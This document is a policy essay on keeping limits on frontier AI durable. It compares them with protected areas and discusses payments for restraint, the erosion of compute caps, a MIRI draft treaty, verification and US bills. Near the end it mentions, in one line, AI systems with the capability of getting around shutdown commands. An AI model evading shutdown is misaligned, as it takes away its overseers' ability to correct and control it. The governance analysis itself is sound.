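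A state company runs the wells, which would bring in nearly $1 billion a year before costs at $60 a barrel. The government therefore loses money by closing them and has so far lost very little by delaying. Millions of voters wanted the wells closed, but none of them controlled the wells or would receive a payment for the closure. A limit with broad support can still fail if the body that must carry it out also profits from breaking it.

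### Releasing the money only when everyone has committed

In project finance for permanence, funders release their money only once all the funding and legal commitments needed for lasting protection are in place. *Project Finance for Permanence Report* (2011) traces the method to Wall Street, where investors use something similar for large, complex projects. Lenders do not want to pay for a project that may be left unfinished.

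A typical deal goes through these steps:

1. The parties choose the areas to protect, estimate what managing them will cost, and work out how the country could eventually cover that cost itself.
2. Donors pledge money but do not hand it over.
3. The parties agree on closing conditions. The government might have to create new parks by law and commit a budget, while the donors have to reach the full sum and set up an independent fund to hold it.
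4. When everyone has met the conditions, the donors deliver all the money in a single closing. If anyone has not, there is no deal.
5. The fund pays out over many years, and each payment has conditions of its own, such as hiring enough staff.
6. The government pays a growing share of the costs as the fund's share falls.

The single closing means no party has to commit first. Otherwise, donors might pay for parks that the government never creates, or the government might give up land for money that never arrives. The closing also sets a deadline for everyone and makes it easy to see who is holding out. Ecuador's fund instead took contributions as they came, so early donors took the risk that others wouldn't follow.

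The last step matters because charities rarely want to pay for parks for ever. Pew Charitable Trusts' *A new collaboration for vast and lasting conservation* describes a partnership that takes on a project only if it sees a clear way to fund the work entirely from within the country.

### What is known about the results

Brazil's ARPA for Life is the largest of the early deals. In 2014 the government, the conservation group WWF and other partners announced a $215 million fund for 60 million hectares of protected areas in the Amazon, according to *PFP report on lessons and outcomes* (2018). The fund is meant to be spent over 25 years while Brazil takes over the full cost.

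The first such deal covered the Great Bear Rainforest, on the coast of British Columbia. Logging companies, environmental groups and First Nations (Indigenous peoples) had fought over the forest for years before the deal closed in 2007. Donors gave C$60 million for a permanent endowment, which spends only its returns, and the federal and provincial governments gave another C$60 million for First Nations' businesses. Future of Good's *How $335 million and a Wall Street-inspired funding model have raised hopes* reports that the endowment has since earned more than C$70 million.

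From 2008 to 2022, First Nations invested more than C$109 million from these funds in 439 projects, which created 1,253 jobs and 123 businesses, according to the Government of Canada's *Great Bear Rainforest*. The deal therefore gave many people a reason to defend it, but these figures don't show how many of the jobs would have existed anyway, or whether the forest would have lost protection without them. In 2016 the province barred industrial logging from 85% of the forest, so protection has grown stronger since the deal closed.

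WWF says that Brazil's ARPA programme helped reduce deforestation in protected areas by 21% between 2008 and 2020, but WWF helped create the programme and is not an independent source. ARPA began in 2002, and the period measured starts six years before the 2014 fund. The figure may therefore show that spending on rangers and equipment saves forest, but it cannot show that the permanence deal made protection last.

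*A big deal for conservation*, an early account of the method by its proponents in Stanford Social Innovation Review, said it was too soon for a rigorous evaluation. It is still largely too soon to judge durability, because Brazil is not due to take over the full cost until about 2039. The real test will come when a government that dislikes the parks has to pay for them alone. Until then, better evidence could come from comparing ARPA's parks with similar parks outside the programme during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency (2019–2022), when Brazil weakened its environmental enforcement.

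Grimwood's *Imperial study highlights overlooked crisis of conservation abandonment* reports that researchers who study abandonment also recommend these deals, and that they say most funders pay for starting projects and few pay for maintaining them. That is a good reason to expect long-term funds to help, but it is based on why projects fail, not on measurements of how well such funds have worked.

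ARPA's fund comes to about $3.60 per hectare over its whole life. That can help pay for park staff, boats and fuel, but it could not compensate anyone for giving up an oilfield. Project finance for permanence suits land that a government has already agreed to protect but might later neglect, so it would have done little for Yasuní.

### Giving local people a stake

Local people can defend a limit for longer than a donor can, provided they gain from it and have some power. South Africa is trying this with farmers. In October 2026 it declared the first 10,226 hectares of the Grasslands National Park, covering 18 properties whose owners keep their land and can go on farming in ways that suit conservation. Bega (2026) writes in *A new kind of national park* that it is the country's first national park created mainly through such agreements with landowners.

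Because the owners joined by choice, the government has fewer opponents to overcome. But relying on volunteers also limits what the method can protect, since an owner with a valuable mineral deposit would be unlikely to sign. The first part of the park took more than seven years to arrange, and it is far too new for anyone to judge whether its protection will last.

People with a stake in the land may still oppose protecting it. Bay told Mongabay that oil companies had divided Waorani communities by promising jobs, schools and health care. The Waorani have little formal power over the closure of the wells, because the government left them out of the committee that oversees it. Local management can also lapse, as it did in the Chilean fisheries and African community groups where members stopped doing the work.

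### Virunga and the limits of outside pressure

Virunga National Park, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows how much outsiders can achieve when they have influence but no legal right. It is Africa's oldest national park and a home of the mountain gorilla. In 2010 a presidential decree approved oil exploration by SOCO International, a London-listed company, across 3,897 square kilometres, nearly half of the park. UNESCO and campaign groups objected, and SOCO stopped exploring in 2014.

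Qin and colleagues count this as a reversal of the 2010 downgrade. But SOCO also advised the government to shrink the park, and a year later the hydrocarbon code opened every protected area in the country to possible oil exploration. In 2018 the government proposed removing 21% of Virunga and part of Salonga National Park from protection to allow drilling. The roughly 50,000 people who depend on the fishery in Virunga's Lake Edward stood to lose from an oil spill but had no veto.

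The government has kept trying since then to find oil in its protected areas. In 2022 it put 27 oil blocks up for auction, some of them overlapping Virunga, and in 2024 it cancelled the auction after receiving few acceptable bids. In 2025 it created the Kivu-Kinshasa Green Corridor, a conservation area that runs west from the Virunga region to the capital. Nearly three-quarters of the corridor overlaps oil and gas blocks from a recent licensing round, according to *Protection That Holds* (Rao and Miller, 2026). Offering a block does not mean anyone will drill in it, and war in the east would deter most companies for now.

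The campaign worked on SOCO because a listed company has investors and a reputation to protect. But it did not change the oil's value to the government, and SOCO's decision did not bind other companies. Campaigners would have had to win again with each new company, and then with parliament. Mongabay's *COP17* (2026) reports that in October 2026 more than 80 organisations were still urging governments to keep mining, oil and gas out of protected areas.

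The park's managers have also tried to build local support by building hydroelectric plants in and around Virunga and selling the electricity to homes and businesses. This gives thousands of customers a practical reason to want the rivers and forests left intact. Their support may last longer than a campaign run from London, though the war makes it hard to tell.

### Who would defend an AI limit

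Nearly everyone would benefit if a limit on frontier AI prevented a catastrophe, so most people are like the visitors who each value a park at $10. Smaller groups have more at stake, and their reasons for supporting a limit differ. The claims about them below are inferences.

Firms that evaluate models or inspect data centres would lose business if the limit ended, so they would probably defend it. Developers too small to reach the limit might defend it too, because it would hold back their largest rivals. Some workers would have a reason to organise for the limit through their unions, because more capable AI could replace their jobs. Countries with no frontier developer might prefer slower development, especially if the limit came with access to existing systems.

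The residents who voted against data centres in November 2026 are less reliable allies than they seem, because a developer could meet most of their objections by offering cheaper power or building elsewhere.

Support from people who benefit from a limit can also make the limit harder to change. A company that profits from a ceiling will want to keep it even after researchers have shown that larger models are safe, and it may oppose lowering the ceiling if its own models would then exceed it. An inspector whose job depends on the limit has a reason to keep finding dangers. The groups that defend a limit should therefore not decide when it is no longer needed.

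### Four ways to pay for restraint

Of the four payments below, only benefit-sharing comes from published proposals about AI. The other three are inferences from conservation and related fields.

**Sharing benefits between states.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons are promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar bargain for AI, called "Chips for Peace". The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (2025) distinguish three things states could share: resources such as chips, access to AI systems, and money made from AI.

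A country that receives a share of the profits from frontier AI gains when companies build larger models, so it may turn against a compute limit. The same problem affects the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe and others proposed in 2020, under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The clause would spread the gains fairly, but it pays out only if a company makes those profits. To support the limit, states should instead share access to models below the ceiling, and a state that breaks the agreement should lose that access.

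A ceiling on training runs would leave most chips free to run existing models, so any compensation should cover only the income their owners lose because of the limit. A stricter agreement that shut chips down would cost far more. If 100,000 chips each rent for $2 an hour, keeping them idle costs their owner about $1.75 billion a year. If the rent then rises to $4, a fixed payment covers only half the loss, and the owner has the same reason to break the deal that Ecuador had when oil became more expensive. Tying the payment to the market rent would solve that problem, but the people paying would have to accept an open-ended bill.

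Payments could also create bad incentives. Bucaram and colleagues quote a criticism of Ecuador's offer from the economist Bård Harstad, that the government was holding the park hostage and demanding a ransom. Companies might likewise buy chips just to be paid not to use them. Paying only for chips that owners had registered before negotiations became public would reduce this risk. And if another country trains the same model, paying one country to leave its chips idle only moves the training elsewhere.

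A developer or a government could deposit money with a third party as a bond and lose it if it broke the limit. American coal companies already post bonds before they start surface mining and get them back when they have restored the land. The economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed refundable deposits for climate agreements in 2009. A bond would fix the main weakness of Ecuador's certificates, because the third party would already hold the money.

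A bond deters a violation only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the violator would gain. If a secret training run would earn a company $10 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, the bond must be more than $20 billion. Large AI companies might be able to raise that much, but they would resist tying it up, and smaller ones could not compete.

If developers get their bond back when the limit is repealed, they have another reason to lobby for repeal. It would be better to return the bond in yearly instalments while the limit stays in force, and to delay the rest for several years if a legislature ends the limit early.

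**An independent fund for inspectors** is the closest match to project finance for permanence, and probably the most practical of the four. An endowment of $2 billion that earned 4% a year after inflation could pay for 400 inspectors at $200,000 each, indefinitely. A hostile government could still repeal the limit, but it could not quietly stop enforcing it by cutting the inspectors' budget. Developers could contribute to the fund, as long as they had no say over whom it hired and could not withdraw their money after a critical report.

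A single closing, at which all the commitments take effect together, could help to start the arrangement. Developers would not have to accept the ceiling until the legislature had passed it, the fund was full and inspectors had a legal right to enter data centres. The same method could work between governments, with each one's limit taking effect only when all the others had met their conditions. However, one party could stall the whole agreement while everyone continued to train larger models, so the deal would need temporary limits during the negotiations.

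### Whether any payment could be large enough

One objection to paying for restraint is that nobody could match what advanced AI might be worth. Donors delivered less than 1% of the $3.6 billion that Ecuador wanted for leaving one group of oilfields undeveloped. If investors believe that AI could do most paid work, they will expect it to be worth trillions of dollars a year, and no fund will match that.

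When a government compares a payment for restraint with the prize for winning the race, though, it also has to consider that it might lose or that the race might end in catastrophe. Suppose two rival countries each value winning at 100, losing at −60, a catastrophe at −500 and both holding back at zero. If there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth about −32 to each country, so neither needs payment to stop, only good evidence that the other has stopped too. If the chance is 1%, racing is worth about 15, so each would want at least 15 in compensation. That is much less than 100 but still more than anyone is likely to offer. A country that felt sure of winning would want far more. Money can therefore close a small gap between governments that already see serious danger, but it cannot persuade a government that sees almost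 no danger.

The objection is stronger for companies. A developer's shareholders would receive much of the profit from a successful model, while the rest of the world would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A voluntary payment large enough to persuade a developer to hold back is hard to imagine, so the limit would have to come from law. The law could restrict developers without compensating them, as most environmental rules do with polluters, though owners might have a claim if a government seized their chips.

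Payments are more useful for smaller purposes that legislation handles badly, such as keeping inspectors employed through a change of government or giving countries without frontier AI a reason to stay in an agreement. These cost a tiny fraction of what AI might earn, much as rangers cost a tiny fraction of what the oil under a park might earn.

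## Keeping a compute limit effective as technology improves

Inspectors with secure funding could enforce a compute limit perfectly for years while it prevented less and less. The limit counts operations, and developers get more out of each operation as training methods and data improve (algorithmic progress). OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. The newer model does much better on a standard test of knowledge, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. A 2020 law capping training compute at GPT-3's level would have allowed both models.

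### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Suppose a legislature caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, that compute has fallen by a factor of 243, so a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap was set. To hold capability constant, the legislature would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. If it leaves the cap unchanged, the limit no longer holds capability at the original level, even if every developer complies.

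A park boundary encloses the same land after fifty years, but a FLOP cap permits more as technology improves. It is more like a limit on the number of boats in a fishing fleet. Engines and sonar improve, so the same number of boats catches more fish. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep and usually put it at a few per cent a year. At 3% a year, a fleet's fishing power doubles in about 23 years. At a threefold yearly improvement, what a FLOP cap permits doubles in under eight months.

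### How fast methods are improving

A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, but the true rate may be higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

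Newer estimates tend to be higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites one of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Its guess includes post-training, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models. The older estimates mostly leave this stage out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a long halt to AI development, has published the highest of these figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, then averages the trends, weighted by the author's judgement.

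The table shows how each rate would affect a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP over five years. The last column is based on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run at the old cap is worth after five years | Cap that holds capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach the new cap |
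|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | About 7½ months |
| Threefold | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²² FLOP | About a month |
| Sixfold | 7.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | About a day |
| Tenfold | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | Under two hours |

All these rates are estimated from limited data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and they can tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training budgets, the most relevant comparison for a fixed cap, and found yearly gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale.

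A compute cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Larger runs may therefore account for some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the measured gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute.

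Relying on this would be unwise because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for frontier models is extrapolated across five more powers of ten. Epoch AI also credits much of the improvement to better data, which a compute cap doesn't stop. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

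### MIRI's draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 would limit compute and restrict research that lets developers do more with the same amount of compute. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and form its first Executive Council. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. The ceiling is deliberately low to leave a margin for better methods. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit.

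Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Governments would update a register of these chips every 90 days, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners could keep running existing models but would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

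The draft restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force.

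The Director-General could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. (The draft does not say whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.)

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to relax the limits, and it does prevent either country from raising the FLOP threshold alone. But if the two cannot agree to lower it, the old threshold stays in force and permits more capability each year. A deadlock over a park boundary, by contrast, preserves the park. The draft's review conferences are three years apart, long enough for a threefold yearly improvement to loosen a threshold 27-fold. With the same improvement, a ceiling that doubled every year during a deadlock would in effect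 rise about sixfold a year.

### Policing research and small computers

Governments that enforced this treaty would question scientists about their work and decide which ideas the scientists could pursue. If methods improved anyway, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and eventually check the computers in people's homes.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they would rather restrict a few thousand specialists now than have governments inspect everyone's computers later. They argue that if research continues, the size of the clusters inspectors must find will shrink by a factor of three each year, until ordinary computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

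They also respond to the broader fear that such a treaty would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without it, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. To limit abuse, they would keep the inspectors' powers narrow and public, and have several countries share control of them.

This reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is near and very dangerous. One of the precedents cited is also discouraging. American export rules treated encryption as a military item until 1996, when the government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. By then, businesses wanted encryption for the internet, so the opportunity cost of restricting it had risen, as would the opportunity cost of restricting AI research.

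The plan also assumes that people do the research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the work. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that this is already starting. If AI systems do the research, inspectors would need to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Monitoring use is much harder, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

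### What inspectors can and cannot verify

Inspectors could start with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers also need no new technology. The largest data centres are easy to find, but smaller clusters are harder.

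Confirming what a chip is doing without exposing commercial or military secrets is much harder than confirming that a forest has been cleared. A satellite can photograph the forest without anyone's permission, but it cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. Engineers have proposed chips that report their own location or use, but these need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would take years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected the best versions to take two to five years.

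Some facts may remain impossible to verify. Barnett points out that a country could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copy survived. That is a strong reason to set a limit before anyone trains such a model.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for better technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and computing records. The inspectors would see trade secrets, but the article contends that spies can already steal most of them.

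The proposal is convincing for known companies whose governments cooperate. It is weaker for secret state programmes, because governments may refuse to open military sites whether or not they are hiding anything there. For now, inspectors can make up for immature technology only with more access, so what they can verify depends largely on how much intrusion each government will accept.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

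Governments want this access because they fear a rival will cheat. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a country would have to react if its rival broke a joint pause in secret. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas and has less to absorb as it gets closer. If both stop, the gap between them stays the same, but the agreement still becomes harder to maintain:

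1. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, each country's capacity for research doubles every year.
2. A secret advance therefore takes less time the later it starts. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after one year it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.
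3. The leader's response window shrinks with it, because the leader has to discover the breach and restart its own work before the follower catches up.
4. Inspectors need more intensive monitoring to have the same chance of finding a breach within a shorter window.
5. Eventually the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, and at least one country prefers to race.

Gan gives a country a score of 2.5 if both countries pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, both countries race and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

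If inspectors find an ongoing breach at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to be 32%, *m* must be about 0.383 ÷ *w*. With a 12-month window, the rate is 0.032 a month.

Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's score by 27 × *m*. Before monitoring is subtracted, cooperation scores 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The rate needed reaches that maximum 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months. By month 24, monitoring would lower each country's score by 1.8, to 0.7, which is less than it would get from racing.

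The table shows how the last workable date changes in a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Each country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
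| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

With monitoring at half the cost, the model stops applying after month 31.8, because the pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

These dates are illustrations based on assumed inputs, not predictions of how long a treaty would last. Gan writes that there is no evidence for estimating how much countries value survival and control, and also chose the monitoring cost for illustration. The more robust result is that the window shrinks as long as chips keep accumulating.

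Even in the months when cooperation works in the model, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Monitoring only makes cheating a bad bet, so a reckless government might still try. Gan also assumes that passing the leader's frozen level gives a decisive advantage. In the full simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, so cheating benefits a country only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

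If a race would be very dangerous, the leader's threat to restart it is not credible. When racing has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than join the race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. In this scenario, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Slowing the clock between the United States and China

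The world's compute may be growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Doubling every six months would mean fourfold growth in a year, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Slower growth would give countries longer to respond.

In Gan's model, both countries stop research on capabilities. If methods kept improving during a pause, they would have much the same effect as extra chips. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better methods, and rounds the result down to about tenfold. A treaty that capped training runs but did not limit chips or research would therefore probably lose its response window faster than in Gan's baseline. That is a serious problem for a long pause, such as the five years in Plan A. MIRI's draft restricts research and lets the Executive Council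 limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

The result for equal compute is the most troubling for the United States and China. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not start at Gan's baseline cost. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, partly because of American export controls. On this model, selling China more powerful chips would shorten the time the United States has to respond to a breach.

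Joint safety research would help without requiring either country to give up chips. In Gan's example, this research lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that both countries would gain from sharing safety tests, because the next breakthrough in testing could come from either.

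American analysts disagree about whether talks with China should go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that restrict China's AI development and modestly restrict America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation. Before a US-China meeting planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress argued that the two governments could at least gain time for safety work to catch up. Shared safety tests would fit any of these approaches, but they would only prolong a pause the two governments had already agreed to.

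### Automatic tightening or case-by-case revision

To keep a cap meaningful, lawmakers can put a schedule in the law or appoint someone to revise the number.

A schedule might cut the cap by two-thirds every year unless lawmakers voted to change it. A deadlock would then leave the limit about as strict as before, and companies could plan ahead. But the right rate is hard to choose. If methods improve only twofold a year, this schedule makes the cap nearly eight times too strict after five years. If they improve tenfold a year, the cap is about 400 times too loose by then.

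Companies would lobby over how quickly the cap should fall before the law passed, and for postponements afterwards. Congress has given in to this kind of pressure before. A 1997 law tied what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors to a formula. When the formula began to require cuts, Congress postponed them more than a dozen times, then abolished the formula in 2015. A schedule of falling caps could also suit the largest AI developers, because it would stop newcomers from training anything as capable as the models those developers already sell.

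With case-by-case revision, regulators can respond to a sudden advance like the transformer. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and use a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than any before it, the panel would adjust the threshold, adding a large safety margin because the tests are still imprecise. MIRI's draft similarly has officials test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need to change.

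A panel is easier to capture quietly. Many of the people who understand frontier training work for developers or may want to later, and developers hold much of the data the panel would need. Companies could weaken the cap without persuading the panel to raise it, by disputing the tests or asking for another study to delay action while their methods improved. Under a treaty, a government with a veto could stall in the same way while its developers caught up.

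Combining a default schedule with a panel that can adjust it would probably work better than using either alone. The cap could fall by a factor of three each year by default, and the panel could speed up or slow down the schedule within fixed bounds. Slowing it would require a public vote and published reasons. The regulator would run its own tests, and panel members could not take money from developers during their terms or for several years afterwards.

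With any of these methods, the cap eventually reaches a level below which it can't practically be lowered. Suppose lawmakers decide that it must never go below 10²² FLOP, because enforcing a lower cap would mean inspecting small businesses and homes. A cap that starts at 10²⁵ and falls threefold a year reaches that floor in a little over six years. If training methods improve tenfold a year and the cap keeps pace, it takes three years. Starting at the draft treaty's 10²⁴, the times are about four years and two. After that, a government that has not slowed research into better training methods would have to regulate something other than training compute, such as what a model can do or who may run it.

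## Judging a proposed AI limit before adopting it

Many of the factors that undid protected areas were visible in advance, such as a nearby road, minerals under the land or a president who could redraw the boundary alone. A legislator can look for equivalents in a proposed AI limit before voting on it. But AI differs from land in at least five ways that affect how long a limit is likely to last.

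### Where the comparison with land fails

A national AI limit is harder to keep effective than a ban on drilling in a park, because a developer can train its next model abroad but an oil company can't move the oil. Moving abroad is less of a problem for the largest training runs, because the developer would have to buy or move tens of thousands of chips and find enough electricity for them, and its home government could refuse to let the chips leave. The threat to leave may weaken the limit more than leaving would, since a government that fears losing the industry has a reason to loosen the limit.

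A national limit also leaves foreign rivals free to carry on, which makes it harder to defend at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use to train their own) and weaker methods to steal. This holds only while Chinese companies depend on American work. In Gan's model, a leader that stops alone loses its lead in about a year, so the pressure on a one-sided limit would probably be greatest then.

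The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of US companies that can build frontier AI at roughly five, and suggests that with so few, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones. Inspectors can watch five companies much more easily than thousands of ranchers, so a limit on frontier AI is easier to enforce. But it is harder to keep in law, because those companies would receive most of the gains from repeal and could easily organise to get it.

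Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. Suppose a limit has a 5% chance of lapsing each year, and its supporters always restore it a year later. A park protected on those terms would probably keep most of its trees. But the chance of at least one lapse in ten years is about 40%, and one lapse might give a developer enough time to train a dangerous model and release it. The limit would then forbid companies from building something anyone could download, which is a strong argument for repealing it. So durability is both harder to achieve and more important for AI than for land.

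Nearly everyone who wants a park wants it to last indefinitely, but supporters of AI limits disagree about how long the limits should last. Proposals range from Anthropic's 14-day wait to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a pause of several years but opposes a permanent ban by one country. These proposals restrict different things, so their lengths aren't strictly comparable. But the disagreement makes any limit harder to keep, because someone who supported a two-year pause may oppose the limit in its third year.

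### Seven questions to ask

The first step is to write down what the limit would prevent if every developer obeyed it. If it would prevent nothing, it isn't worth assessing further, however long it might last. The next step is to ask the questions below, each paired with an early sign that the limit is failing.

1. **What will the limit cost its opponents in three years?** Compare what it would allow then with what developers would otherwise do. The cost today is a poor guide, because frontier training runs will be 64 times larger in three years if compute keeps doubling every six months. *Early sign:* companies order chips or sign leases for runs that the limit would forbid.
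2. **Who can undo it, and by what vote?** List everyone who would have to agree to a repeal. Then list the officials who could weaken the limit without one, by granting waivers or declining to enforce it. *Early sign:* government lawyers claim that an official has more discretion than people had thought, as the Justice Department did a year before the 2026 cut to Bears Ears.
3. **Can one broad law remove it along with others?** Most recorded park rollbacks came from acts that covered more than one park. *Early sign:* a clause about AI appears in a budget, defence or trade bill.
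4. **Who loses if it ends?** Name people who would lose money or a legal right. General support is not enough, as the oil wells still running in Yasuní show. *Early sign:* a developer openly breaks the limit and nobody takes it to court.
5. **Who pays for enforcement?** If the money comes from a yearly budget, a hostile government can keep the law and dismiss the inspectors. *Early sign:* posts stay empty and evaluations run late.
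6. **Does its threshold keep its meaning?** A fixed compute figure permits more capability each year as training methods improve. *Early sign:* a model below the threshold performs as well as one above it.
7. **How can it be relaxed properly?** Find out what test developers must pass, who judges the result and what happens if the judges cannot agree. *Early sign:* exemptions multiply while nobody works on the test.

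The seven answers should stay separate, because averaging their scores could make a well-drafted law with no inspectors look respectable when it is a failure.

### Two proposals before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has safety rules in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

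According to the official summary from Sanders and Casar, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

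The SAFE AI Act would regulate frontier AI without banning it. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe its main provisions:

- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them.
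- Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
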